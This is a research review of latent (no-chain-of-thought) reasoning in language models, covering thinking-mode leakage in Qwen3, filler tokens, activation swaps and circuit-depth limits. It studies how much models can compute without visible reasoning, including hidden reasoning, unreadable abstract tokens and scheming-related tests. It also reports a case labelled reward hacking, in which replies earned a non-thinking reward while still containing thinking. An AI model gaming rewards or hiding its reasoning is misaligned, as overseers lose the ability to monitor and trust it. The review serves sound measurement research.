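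One would expect this if the difficulty is turning an output back into an input. It also suggests that repeating layers alone isn't enough, which weakens Subramani's explanation of Astra's success. However, small networks trained on artificial text may be a poor guide to Astra. Zhang and Chen's own design became less reliable when they trained it to predict every token, which is how companies train language models. Its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it retained both facts.

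These studies are consistent with each other if a model can combine two facts only when the item linking them has already served as a link in its training. Hay had never served as one, and neither had the people in Karmim and colleagues' second group, whereas many sentences on the internet use Scala or the United States this way. But nobody has tested this explanation directly in a large commercial model, and Karmim and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary long documents might provide the necessary training in other ways.

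Scale probably matters as well. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models that were nearly perfect on single questions about birth years mostly did little better than guessing on two-hop versions. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, got about half of them right, and they lost most of that advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. The failure of smaller models is therefore weak evidence of what much larger ones can do.

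### Did the models ever need to write the middle step?

A correct answer to a well-designed multi-hop question, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Dallas, is evidence of latent reasoning, but it is not evidence that the model ever needed to write the middle step.

Balesni and colleagues tested more directly whether practice with written steps helps. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B with written two-hop reasoning among its examples and another without it. The reasoning examples made the model much better at answering with written steps, but its immediate answers stayed at chance with or without them.

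Karmim and colleagues likewise compared training text that named the bridge with text that left it out. When GPT-2 had to answer immediately, it got 2% of two-hop questions right if it was trained on ordinary sentences that always named the bridge, and 54% if it was trained on sentences that left it out. Training on both kinds raised this to 68%, but in a model with a design like Llama's, adding the sentences that named the bridge lowered accuracy from 69% to 58%. These results show that a model can get plenty of practice at writing the middle step and still be unable to answer without writing it. They don't show that two-hop reasoning can't be internalised, because neither team removed the written steps gradually, as Deng and colleagues did with multiplication.

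## Does turning off thinking mode remove written reasoning?

Hybrid models have a non-thinking mode, which skips the long reasoning section they otherwise write before the reply. The reply itself can still contain thousands of tokens of working, so accuracy in non-thinking mode is not the same as accuracy without chain-of-thought. It can rise because the model is writing down more of its reasoning rather than internalising it.

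### The empty thinking block

Qwen3, a family of open hybrid models, uses the same parameters in thinking and non-thinking modes, and only the prompt differs. In thinking mode, the model writes an opening marker, its reasoning, a closing marker, and then the answer. In non-thinking mode, the software that formats the prompt adds both markers with only blank lines between them, so the model starts writing at a point where its reasoning already appears to be over.

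With thinking mode off, a model can still work through the problem in its reply. When Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 90 AIME problems, it scored 17% in non-thinking mode, with replies that averaged 2,700 tokens. An AIME answer has at most three digits, so almost none of those tokens were the answer. In thinking mode, the model scored 74% and wrote at least 16,000 tokens per problem. The 57-point difference is therefore between short written solutions and very long ones, and it doesn't measure how often the model would be right if it had to answer immediately.

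The switch between modes depends on a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a layer draws on. About 90% of Qwen3's heads give the empty block less than 1% of their attention. Zhu and colleagues prevented the 5% of heads that attend to the block most from reading it during the reply. This moved Qwen3-8B's activations 78% of the way to thinking mode, measured along the direction that separates the two modes, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads. The empty block thus acts as a signal to a few heads and leaves the model's ability to reason at length intact.

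Other reasoning models can go on reasoning despite such a signal. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, added a sentence such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" to the prompt. The model still resumed reasoning in 9% of its replies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and in 43% on the harder AIME. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 73% of the AIME problems at least once, but only 47% when the researchers excluded the replies in which it had resumed reasoning. Part of that drop comes from counting fewer attempts. Still, a tester who assumed that the added sentence had prevented reasoning would have wrongly credited the model with solving many problems without it.

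### How well do the modes separate?

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that has no thinking mode. They measured the length of replies and counted reflective words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". GPQA, the third benchmark in the table, consists of very hard science questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B accuracy, thinking | Qwen3-8B accuracy, non-thinking | Qwen3-8B tokens, thinking | Qwen3-8B tokens, non-thinking | Qwen2.5-7B tokens |
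|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 93% | 83% | 4,384 | 958 | 703 |
| AIME 2024 | 63% | 24% | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 |
| GPQA | 59% | 48% | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 |

Qwen3-8B used 646 reflective words across all its MATH500 replies in non-thinking mode, compared with 83,703 in thinking mode. Qwen2.5 used none. Wang and colleagues conclude that non-thinking mode only partly suppresses Qwen3's reasoning, and that Qwen2.5 answers without any.

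The second half of that conclusion can't be right if "reasoning" means chain-of-thought. Qwen2.5 wrote 1,729 tokens on average for AIME problems, whose answers have at most three digits, so its replies must have contained working, even though they didn't include reflective words such as "wait". Those words are a sign of the self-correcting style that models use in thinking mode, and a model can write out a complete solution without them. The prompt in the researchers' printed example also includes the instruction to "reason step by step", so some of the working in non-thinking mode is there because the tester requested it.

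Their own follow-up shows that counting reflective words misses much of the written reasoning. They asked another model, GPT-OSS-20B, to judge whether replies contained reasoning. In one set of AIME replies, Qwen3-8B used only 24 reflective words in total, but the judge found written reasoning in 98% of the replies. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and three benchmarks, it found reasoning in 92 to 100% of replies in non-thinking mode.

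Wang and colleagues also trained copies of a Qwen2.5 base model on different mixtures of examples. A copy trained only on non-thinking examples scored 53% on MATH500, with replies that averaged 430 tokens and contained no reflective words. A copy trained on both thinking and non-thinking examples scored 77% in non-thinking mode, but its replies averaged 2,971 tokens and contained 64,622 reflective words in total. The higher score therefore doesn't show that practice with long reasoning improved the model's direct answers, as internalisation would predict, because the second copy seems to have still written out its reasoning.

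The researchers then found that they could reduce this leakage by training on more data, using a larger share of non-thinking examples, or teaching the model to reason before teaching it to switch modes. Their final recipe cut non-thinking replies on MATH500 from 1,086 tokens to 586, while accuracy stayed at about 63%, so the extra text had apparently contributed little. On MMLU-STEM, a set of exam questions in science and mathematics, replies shrank from 2,014 tokens to 957 and accuracy fell from 81% to 61%. The recipes differ in several ways, but the obvious explanation is that much of the earlier MMLU-STEM score came from written reasoning.

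*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) attributes the leakage to the two modes sharing parameters. It gives each mode its own feed-forward parameters, which process each token separately within a layer. This reduced leakage and raised accuracy in non-thinking mode, so reducing visible reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy.

### When training in non-thinking mode brings thinking back

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3, a hybrid model, only in non-thinking mode. At each step, the model wrote five replies to each of 256 mathematics questions, and a program checked the final answers. Training then made the correct replies more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward did not depend on how the model reached its answer.

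This training raised Qwen3-8B's non-thinking accuracy from 17% to 43%. The researchers argue that the gain comes largely from "thinking leakage", meaning that training reactivated the reasoning the model already did in thinking mode. Results changed in the same direction for all three model sizes they trained.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per reply, before and after | 2,700 → 7,200 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,500 → 4,700 |
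| Reflective words per reply, before and after | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
| Think win rate after training | 94% | 86% | 84% |
| Shift of activations towards thinking mode | 56% | 40% | 21% |

The think win rate uses the original model as a judge. It reads a finished reply twice, once after the prompt for thinking mode and once after the prompt for non-thinking mode. For a reply of n tokens y₁, …, yₙ, the score is

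(1/n) Σ [log P(yₜ | thinking prompt, earlier tokens) − log P(yₜ | non-thinking prompt, earlier tokens)].

If a token has a probability of 0.54 after the first prompt and 0.50 after the second, it adds about 0.08 to the sum. The win rate is the chance that a random reply from the trained model gets a higher score than a random non-thinking reply from the original model, with ties counting half, so it is 50% before training. The original model's thinking text has a win rate of 100%.

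The 94% win rate measures how often one of two replies scored higher, not how close the replies came to thinking mode. In length and number of reflective words, the trained model's replies were still far from those in thinking mode, which contained about 120 to 130 reflective words.

These measures also can't show where the accuracy came from. Reinforcement learning might have taught the model new problem-solving methods that happen to resemble its thinking. So the researchers intervened in the model itself, first by exaggerating the effect of training. They tested models with parameters W₀ + cΔW, where W₀ is the original parameters and ΔW is the change made by training. Setting c = 1 gives the trained model, and larger values move the parameters further in the same direction without more training.

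| c | Accuracy | Tokens per reply | Replies with a marker that closes the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 7,700 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 10,500 | 6% |
| 2 | 69% | 14,200 | 19% |
| 3 | 72% | 19,200 | 51% |
| 4 | 61% | 24,700 | 54% |
| 5 | 42% | 28,400 | 41% |

Accuracy came close to thinking mode's 74% but never exceeded it. It fell beyond c = 3, as more replies reached the 32,768-token limit.

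The paper's most striking result is in the last column. In non-thinking mode, the prompt had already closed the thinking block, and the original model never wrote the closing marker in 1,260 replies. The exaggerated models always wrote it exactly once, typically 91% of the way through the reply, compared with 92% in thinking mode. It is hard to see why learning a new way of doing mathematics would make a model close a section it had never opened, and at nearly the same place as in thinking mode.

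An earlier stage of training supports the same conclusion. After 15 steps, the model scored 19%, about the same as before training, but when the researchers multiplied those first changes by seven, accuracy reached 68%. So little training can't have taught the model enough mathematics to explain such a jump, but it could easily have begun to switch on a behaviour it already had. The researchers chose their values of c on the same 90 problems they used for testing, so the peaks of 68% and 72% are probably a little too high.

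### Swapping activations

In the next experiment, one model wrote a reply while a second model read the same tokens. At every layer except the last, Zhu and colleagues replaced the first model's activations along eight directions with the second model's. They had chosen these directions beforehand to capture how the original model's activations differ between the modes.

When the trained Qwen3-8B wrote replies with the original model's values along these directions, its accuracy fell from 41% to 24%. (The starting accuracy was 41% rather than 43% because the researchers had sampled new replies.) The original model had scored 19%, so the exchange removed 75% of the gain from training. Replies shrank from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. In the reverse exchange, the original model's accuracy rose from 19% to 30%, half the gain from training, and its replies grew from 2,700 tokens to 4,500.

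Almost any large disturbance might damage a model, so the experiment included two controls. Swapping eight random directions had almost no effect on the trained model. Swapping the eight directions along which activations vary most in non-thinking mode removed 22% of the gain, much less than 75%.

The 75% is a rough figure because each condition had 180 replies, two per problem, which gives the 17-point fall a margin of error of about ten points. But the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, and together with the stray closing markers it is good evidence that most of the gain came from existing reasoning becoming available in a new mode.

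Rewarding correct answers brings back thinking because correct replies tended to resemble thinking slightly more than wrong replies to the same question, by about three percentile points on the judge's score. In a test of a single training update, the model moved towards thinking mode, but when the researchers shuffled the rewards among the replies, it moved slightly away. The reward encourages more written working because it does not penalise it.

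Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from written reasoning that appears in non-thinking mode. According to *Thinking Leakage* (2026), a separate audit of hybrid models, one group called this reward hacking because replies earned the higher reward for non-thinking answers while still containing the thinking. Another group saw a similar effect in Qwen3-4B and concluded that training had unlocked a latent ability to reason. *Thinking Leakage* disputes this second conclusion because a hybrid model could already use that ability in thinking mode.

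Zhu and colleagues' results don't rule out some new learning. About a quarter of the gain remained after the exchange, and training also changed the model's activations considerably in directions unrelated to thinking mode. The researchers also pushed the original model's activations towards thinking until the model used about as many reflective words as the trained one. Its replies grew to 6,200 tokens, but it solved only 29% of the problems, while the trained model solved 43%. This comparison is noisy because it used one reply per problem, but it suggests that training did more than make replies longer and more reflective.

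All three models belong to one family, and the largest has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained them only on mathematics, tested them only on AIME problems, and ran the scaling and exchange experiments only on Qwen3-8B. Larger models, or models trained on a wider range of tasks, might behave differently. The experiments also never required the models to answer immediately, so we don't know whether no-CoT accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Finding out would require the before-and-after comparison described earlier, with the written working removed.

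### Checking that the working is gone

Users can't turn off thinking for Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Google Cloud's documentation. Google's guide for developers gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a minimum thinking budget of 128 tokens, and warns that even the "minimal" level offered on some other models doesn't guarantee that thinking is off. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt started Gemini 3 Pro's replies for it and also showed it 20 solved examples, which greatly reduced how often it wrote out its reasoning.

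Greenblatt also capped the output at 20 tokens. A cap should leave room for the longest correct answer and very little else, so that a model that starts to explain itself runs out of space. The cap also limits hidden thinking if those tokens count towards it. One user's report, *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, describes a limit of 2,048 tokens that left only about 80 for visible content because thinking had used up the rest. Greenblatt then raised his cap, which should have improved the scores if hidden reasoning was helping and lacked space, but they barely changed.

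Even 20 tokens can hold a useful step. For the question about the Nobel Prize and rubidium, a model could write down the intermediate year, as in "1937: Roger Martin du Gard", and stay well within the limit. So testers also have to inspect the output. Greenblatt accepted only the answer itself, allowing a few fixed openings such as "answer:", and counted any other text before it as a mistake.

For longer replies, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists phrases that indicate exposed reasoning, such as "let me check" and "my preliminary judgment is". Searching for these phrases helps find written reasoning, but Qwen3-8B's AIME replies show that it can miss nearly all of it. Flagging every reply longer than an answer needs to be is cruder but catches more. Tool calls need checking too, because the blog post *what is reasoning* reports that some older models wrote their reasoning into command-line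 commands when thinking was disabled. The simplest way to prevent this is to give the model no tools.

Hidden reasoning doesn't appear in the output, so testers have to rely on the provider's count of it. Google's service has a field for the number of thinking tokens, which is better evidence than the summaries of the model's thoughts that users can request. But the model may have reasoned even when the field is missing. One user of *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview* found that the field appeared at the high and medium thinking levels but not at the low one. The user who reported the 2,048-token limit was charged about 50 times the expected amount because an outdated software kit didn't report thinking tokens. Google charges for the full reasoning, so an unexpectedly large bill can reveal reasoning that the count leaves out.

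Greenblatt had to rely on an intermediary, OpenRouter, to pass on any reasoning from Gemini. Whether Gemini reasoned also depended on the sampling settings. On Gao's harder question about Euler's age and a cube, Gemini 3 Pro consistently reasoned when Greenblatt sampled without randomness. With a little randomness, he could resample until it answered without reasoning, and all eight of those answers were correct.

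Testers also must decide how to treat replies that fail these checks. Suppose 40 of 100 replies contain reasoning, and 30 of the other 60 are correct. Marking the 40 as wrong, as Greenblatt did, gives a score of 30%. Discarding them, as Baherwani and colleagues did, gives 50%. The first figure is probably too low, since the model might have answered some of the 40 correctly without reasoning, and the second may be too high, as with Claude Opus 4.6. Reporting both figures and the number of failed replies lets readers see how much the result depends on this choice.

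## Why do filler tokens and prompt format change the scores?

Even when a model writes no reasoning before its answer, its score depends on the rest of the prompt. Some models that must answer immediately do better if the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, or includes the question five times. Researchers call the numbers "filler tokens" because they contain no information about the question.

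### More positions, but no longer chain

A model computes activations at every layer for every token it reads, including filler. In a model with 60 layers, 100 filler tokens after the question add 6,000 layer computations. Each can use what lower layers computed for the question and earlier filler, and the model can use all 6,000 results when it answers.

However, filler doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent steps, because any such chain is still limited to the model's 60 layers. Written steps avoid this limit by feeding results back in as text, but fixed filler can't, because it is the same whatever the model has computed. By contrast, *Thinking Without Words* (2026) introduces abstract tokens as a form of reasoning that people can't read. If a model chooses these tokens itself, its choice can pass a result on to later steps.

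Filler should therefore help most with work a model can do in parallel, such as looking up two numbers before adding them. It can also help with a chain of steps short enough to fit in the model's layers. For instance, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on Greenblatt's two-hop questions from 46% to 60%. Perhaps the extra positions give the model more chances to retrieve each fact in time to use it.

### Which models benefit

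Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises the early evidence. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with full stops and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only after training on written steps that could be done in parallel.

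Newer models can use filler without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition problems rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt either included filler or repeated the problem. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which improved from 19% to 22% with repeats.

The table shows how many percentage points several models gained or lost. The filler was a count to 100 for the arithmetic problems and to 300 for the competition problems. In the repeat condition, each arithmetic problem appeared ten times and each competition problem five times.

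| Model | Arithmetic, filler | Arithmetic, repeats | Competition, filler | Competition, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11.9 | +13.0 | +5.8 | +6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −21.4 | +15.1 | +7.2 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +1.2 | +8.3 | +2.1 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.2 | −0.7 | +1.1 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro's 21-point loss may be weak evidence about its arithmetic, because Greenblatt marked any reply with reasoning as wrong, and in the multi-hop tests some amounts of filler made Gemini models reason much more often. GPT-5.1's 2.2-point loss is barely statistically significant, and one or two such results could easily arise by chance among dozens of comparisons.

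Repeating the problem often helps weaker models more than adding filler does. One possible reason is that a transformer processes each token using only the text up to that point, so it processes the early numbers in a problem before it reaches the question. In the second copy, it can process those numbers using the question from the first.

The gain came from the filler tokens themselves, not from the prompt's statement that the model would have "extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5. When the prompt mentioned filler but included none, the model scored 45.8%, about the same as with the ordinary prompt. It scored 50.4% when given filler without an explanation, and 51.1% when the prompt described the filler as a distraction.

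Repeats lengthen the no-CoT time horizon of the models that benefit from them by a factor of about 1.3, or 0.4 doublings. At one doubling every nine months, that equals three to four months of progress.

The effect persists in much newer models. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, counting to 500 raised GPT-6 Astra's score on competition maths by 12.4 points, from 77.1%. The service reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the 71,000 replies. But on 106 numerical-answer questions about strategic scheming, counting to ten lowered the score by 14.2 points, while counting to 500 lowered it by only 3.8, which could be chance. If the added computation caused the drop, we would expect more filler to lower the score further, so the small change in format seems a likelier cause.

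### What the model does with the filler

Brauer and colleagues studied the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to solve short systems of equations. For example, a problem might set bec to 50 and cad to 2 × bec − 21, add some irrelevant variables, and ask for 2 × cad − 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36% on a slightly easier version.

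The researchers translated the activations at each filler position into the tokens they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, one number appeared early in the filler and the other appeared later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

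To test whether the model used these values, the researchers took pairs of equation problems that differed in the middle value (79 in the example above). They replaced the information available to later tokens from one problem's filler with the corresponding information from the other's. This swap changed DeepSeek V3's answer 35% of the time. The model gave the other problem's exact answer only 6% of the time, but that answer rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of likely tokens. Random damage would not favour that number, so this is good evidence that the model used what it had computed over the filler.

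The order in which the values appeared is also consistent with filler adding positions without lengthening the chain of steps. Without filler, the intermediate values of an equation problem formed in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they formed in the same order of layers but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. This is a visual comparison of averages for a single task.

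Filler helped mainly when it came after the question. In a test by Baherwani and colleagues, Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% on four-digit multiplication without filler, 73.4% with filler before the question and 80.7% with filler after it. When filler comes first, the model can't use it to process a question it hasn't read yet.

### Gains without extra work on the question

The same researchers tested 13 models on arithmetic, multiplication and counting the variables in a piece of code. They used 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, prime numbers and the digits of pi, but did not test every combination of model, task and filler. Gains reached 13 points but varied widely between models and tasks. Filler that counted from 1 to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score by 11.2 points on arithmetic and 10.0 on multiplication. It raised DeepSeek V3.2's multiplication score by 7.3 points but did not improve its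 arithmetic score, and GLM-5 had no significant gain on either task.

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but this figure is unreliable because, when told to write the filler itself, the model wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies, and the researchers discarded those. When Opus 4.5 reasoned in 61% of its replies, 67.4% of the rest were correct. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, which almost eliminated reasoning, it scored 57% to 58%. Discarding replies had therefore added about as much to Opus 4.5's score as the filler did.

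The kind of filler that works best can depend on how many solved examples the prompt contains. With no examples, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication. With five or ten examples, the kinds that had lowered accuracy most gave the highest accuracy, and those that had raised it most gave the lowest.

In this reversal, the ranking of fillers is clearer without examples than with ten. With 100 filler tokens and no examples, the effects of the 17 kinds of filler had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. With ten examples it was 1.2 points, which is close to what chance can produce on 1,000 problems. In five runs with ten examples, the gain from random numbers ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 points. The exact ranking with ten examples is therefore uncertain, but a filler can clearly be harmful in one prompt and harmless in another.

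If filler helped only by adding computation about the question, it should stop helping when its tokens can't attend to the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-235B by blocking the filler's attention to all earlier text. The model scored 57.3% on multiplication with no filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with the blocked filler. In another set of runs, the scores were 41.8%, 47.2% and 48.8%, in the same order.

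Blocked filler can't contain work on the particular problem, so something else must have produced these gains. The researchers suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or that the answer's position in the text may matter.

This doesn't contradict the findings on DeepSeek V3, because the models and tasks differ, and a gain of a few points on multiplication could easily have a different cause from a gain of 30 points on equations. But showing that a model used the filler to reason requires an experiment such as swapping the filler's contents between problems, because a rise in accuracy with filler is not enough.

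### What one score can measure

Opus 4.5 scores 45% or 51% depending on the prompt, though its parameters are the same. A no-CoT score therefore reflects both the prompt and the skill that training has stored in the parameters. It isn't an upper limit on that skill, since a different prompt might bring out more.

The average score can also hide how many answers change. On sums of two atomic numbers, adding counting filler changed DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right on 135 of 1,500 questions. The significance level that Brauer and colleagues report implies that roughly 80 others went from right to wrong. The net gain was only three or four percentage points, although about one answer in seven changed.

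Someone who wants to know the most a model can do without visible reasoning should try several prompts, but reporting only the best score would exaggerate the result. Suppose 17 kinds of filler have no real effect, but chance moves each score with a standard deviation of one point. The best of them will appear to add about 1.8 points on average. Choosing the filler on one set of questions and reporting its score on another avoids this exaggeration.

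Filler also affects comparisons over time, because newer models are better at using it. On competition problems, Opus 4.5 beats GPT-4 by 28.6 points without filler and by 34.1 with it. Researchers testing for internalised reasoning should therefore use the same filler before and after training, and ideally also test without filler both times. Otherwise, a model that has learned to use filler better could look like one that has internalised its written steps.

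### When the format hides an ability

An unfamiliar format can make a model look much less capable than it is. Qwen3.5-397B got none of 1,000 multiplication problems right when Baherwani and colleagues gave it no examples, and 90.6% when they gave it ten. A model can't learn to multiply four-digit numbers from ten questions with answers but no working, so it must already have been able to, and the examples presumably showed it how to reply.

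Examples are not always enough, though. On arithmetic, the same model scored 0.9% with ten examples when the researchers ran it themselves, and 18.9% through a commercial service.

Repeating the question can sometimes substitute for examples. When Opus 4.5 had to add two recalled facts with no examples, stating the question five times raised its score from 64.7% to 84.7%. Adding ten examples to the repeats raised it only to 85.7%. Greenblatt doesn't know why. These scores don't show whether the repeats let the model do more computation or made it clearer what kind of reply to give.

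Testers can look for format problems by counting invalid replies separately from wrong answers and by including a few very easy questions. If a model that can multiply four-digit numbers with written steps fails at 3 × 4 in the no-CoT format, the format is causing the failure.

This matters most when comparing scores before and after training, because training can teach a model the format. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B on multiplication, with filler but no written working. Its accuracy with no examples and no filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. But before this training, the model had already scored about 70% when the prompt contained ten examples, so much of the gain could have come from learning how to reply rather than from better mental arithmetic.

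## What can a model compute before it writes anything?

A better prompt can bring out more of what a model can do, but it doesn't add layers, and the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantified this limit by breaking the computation down into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and counting the longest series in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the count for one forward pass is at most 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations. Most of a transformer's series comes from adding up long lists of numbers inside the layers, as Sheffield and colleagues explain, so the count doesn't measure reasoning steps.

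### Adding 25 numbers

The number of steps a problem takes depends on how the computation is arranged. Adding 25 numbers modulo 7 one at a time, starting from 0, takes 25 steps, and each step needs the total from the step before.

The pairing method that shallow counting networks could use reduces the 25 numbers to 13 (12 sums and one number left over), then to 7, 4, 2 and 1. This takes 24 additions but only five rounds.

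Pairing skips most of the running totals. It computes the totals of the first 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers and of all 25, but not, for example, the total of the first 7. Someone who searched the network for the steps of the written method would find few of them, even if the network got every answer right.

Pairing also works for some tasks in which order matters. Two successive rearrangements of five objects are equivalent to a single rearrangement, so a network could combine neighbouring pairs in each round, reducing 25 rearrangements to one in five rounds and a million in 20. Tsilivis and colleagues cite a proof that transformers have such shallow solutions for every task in which each new input updates the current state, drawn from a fixed set.

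Because order doesn't matter in addition, a network can also add all the numbers at once, by counting the 1s, the 2s and so on and working out the remainder from the counts. This takes the same number of rounds for 25 numbers as for 25 million. No such method is known for combining rearrangements of five objects.

### Constant-depth circuits

Computer scientists study these limits using circuits, which are networks of simple components called gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same as the input gets longer, and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, each of which can read any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

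Majority gates make it possible to count, so TC0 contains more than one might expect, including multiplication, division and sorting.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single forward pass of a transformer fits within TC0 if the model has a fixed number of layers and stores each number with modest precision. Merrill and colleagues extend this to any procedure that runs the model a fixed number of times. Ten runs are ten times as deep as one, but the depth still doesn't grow with the input. A model can get beyond TC0 only if the number of runs grows with the input, as it does when the model writes a step for every item in a list.

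### The ceiling of a task

For inputs of length n, a task's ceiling can be defined exactly as the highest probability of a correct answer that any circuit with depth at most d and at most nˢ gates can achieve, where d and s are fixed in advance. Without the size limit, a circuit could store every answer. A large lookup table could hold the answers for all of the roughly 13 million lists of four rearrangements drawn from a set of 60, but there are about 10²²⁷ lists of 128.

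He and colleagues call a task inherently serial if no constant-depth circuit gets every input right. It is average-case serial if the best accuracy such circuits can reach also stays below 100% by some fixed margin, and maximally serial if that accuracy is no better than guessing.

In their main examples, the task is to find the result of applying a list of rearrangements in order. S5 is the set of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, and A5 is the set of the 60 of these that take an even number of swaps.

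| Task | Ceiling on long lists | Degree of seriality |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random numbers modulo 60 | 100% | Not serial |
| Combining A5 rearrangements when at most three in almost every list change anything | Nearly 100% | Inherently serial |
| Combining random S5 rearrangements | 1 in 60 | Average-case serial |
| Combining random A5 rearrangements | 1 in 60 | Maximally serial |

In the second task, a circuit can pick out the few rearrangements that matter and combine only those. With S5, it can count how many rearrangements in the list take an odd number of swaps. This count determines whether the result is odd or even, which leaves 60 candidates instead of 120 and doubles the chance of guessing correctly. The shortcut doesn't help with A5, where every rearrangement is even.

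The hardness of the S5 and A5 tasks depends on the unproved assumption that NC1 contains problems that are not in TC0. NC1 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does with pairing. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the A5 task is as hard as any problem in NC1, so it lies outside TC0 if and only if the assumption is true. He and colleagues described the question as open in September 2026. AI systems have since settled several old conjectures in the field, but the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) did not include this one among the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that it listed on 7 October.

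By itself, the assumption only implies that a constant-depth circuit must get *some* A5 lists wrong. To show that it can't beat guessing on random lists, the researchers disguise one list as another. Between each pair of neighbours, they insert a random rearrangement and its reverse, which cancel out, and merge each with the neighbour next to it. They also add random rearrangements at the two ends, which they can undo afterwards. The new list looks completely random, but the original list's result can be worked out from the new one's. If a circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, its answers to many disguised versions of any list would together reveal the right answer. A constant-depth circuit could then solve every list, which contradicts the assumption.

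### Necessity, depth and locality

From the ceiling, He and colleagues derive three theorems about chain-of-thought. The theorems hold for every transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal studied, regardless of how it was trained or whether a person could follow what it writes.

The necessity theorem covers a model that writes out its steps and then has them replaced by something that doesn't depend on them, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question. Its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, because the model may have run thousands of times to write the steps, but none of that computation affects the answer. The answer depends only on a simple procedure that produces the replacement and one run of the model, which together form a constant-depth circuit.

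According to the depth theorem, no constant-depth procedure can imitate the written steps of a model whose accuracy is above the ceiling. Imitation is measured by total variation distance, which is 0 if two procedures produce the same texts with the same probabilities and 1 if they never produce the same text. Replacing the model's steps with text from an imitator at distance η changes the model's accuracy by at most η. By the necessity theorem, the accuracy after this replacement is at most the ceiling, so η must be at least the model's original accuracy minus the ceiling. For example, if a model solves 90% of long A5 lists, where the ceiling is 1.7%, every constant-depth imitator is at a distance of at least 0.88 from the model.

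The locality theorem concerns how a model produces its answer after finishing its steps. The model does this in one run, which is a constant-depth circuit. A constant-depth circuit can therefore compute the answer from the question and the finished steps at least as accurately as the model does. Any work that needs more depth must already have happened in the written steps.

These results limit internalisation in the strict sense defined by Tsilivis and colleagues, which requires the model to give the same answer as the procedure on every input. If the assumption about NC1 is true, no standard transformer can internalise a procedure that solves A5 lists of every length.

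### Small transformers without written steps

He and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers with two, four or eight layers from scratch. Models that learned to write the result after each rearrangement solved every A5 list of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced those steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

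Other networks learned to answer without writing anything. During training, they received the correct running result at every position in the list, which helps far more than the final answer alone. Networks with two layers could keep track of about eight rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. If each layer had done the work of one written step, they could have managed only two, four and eight. They must have combined many rearrangements in parallel, as the wide, shallow networks trained to count did.

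Networks trained only on final answers learned nothing, even for addition modulo 60 with lists of eight numbers, where the ceiling on accuracy is 100%. On another task with a ceiling of 100%, the networks that received running results got only 25% of lists of 128 right. They worked out the part of the answer that counting can reveal and guessed among the four remaining possibilities. Training can therefore leave a network far below its ceiling.

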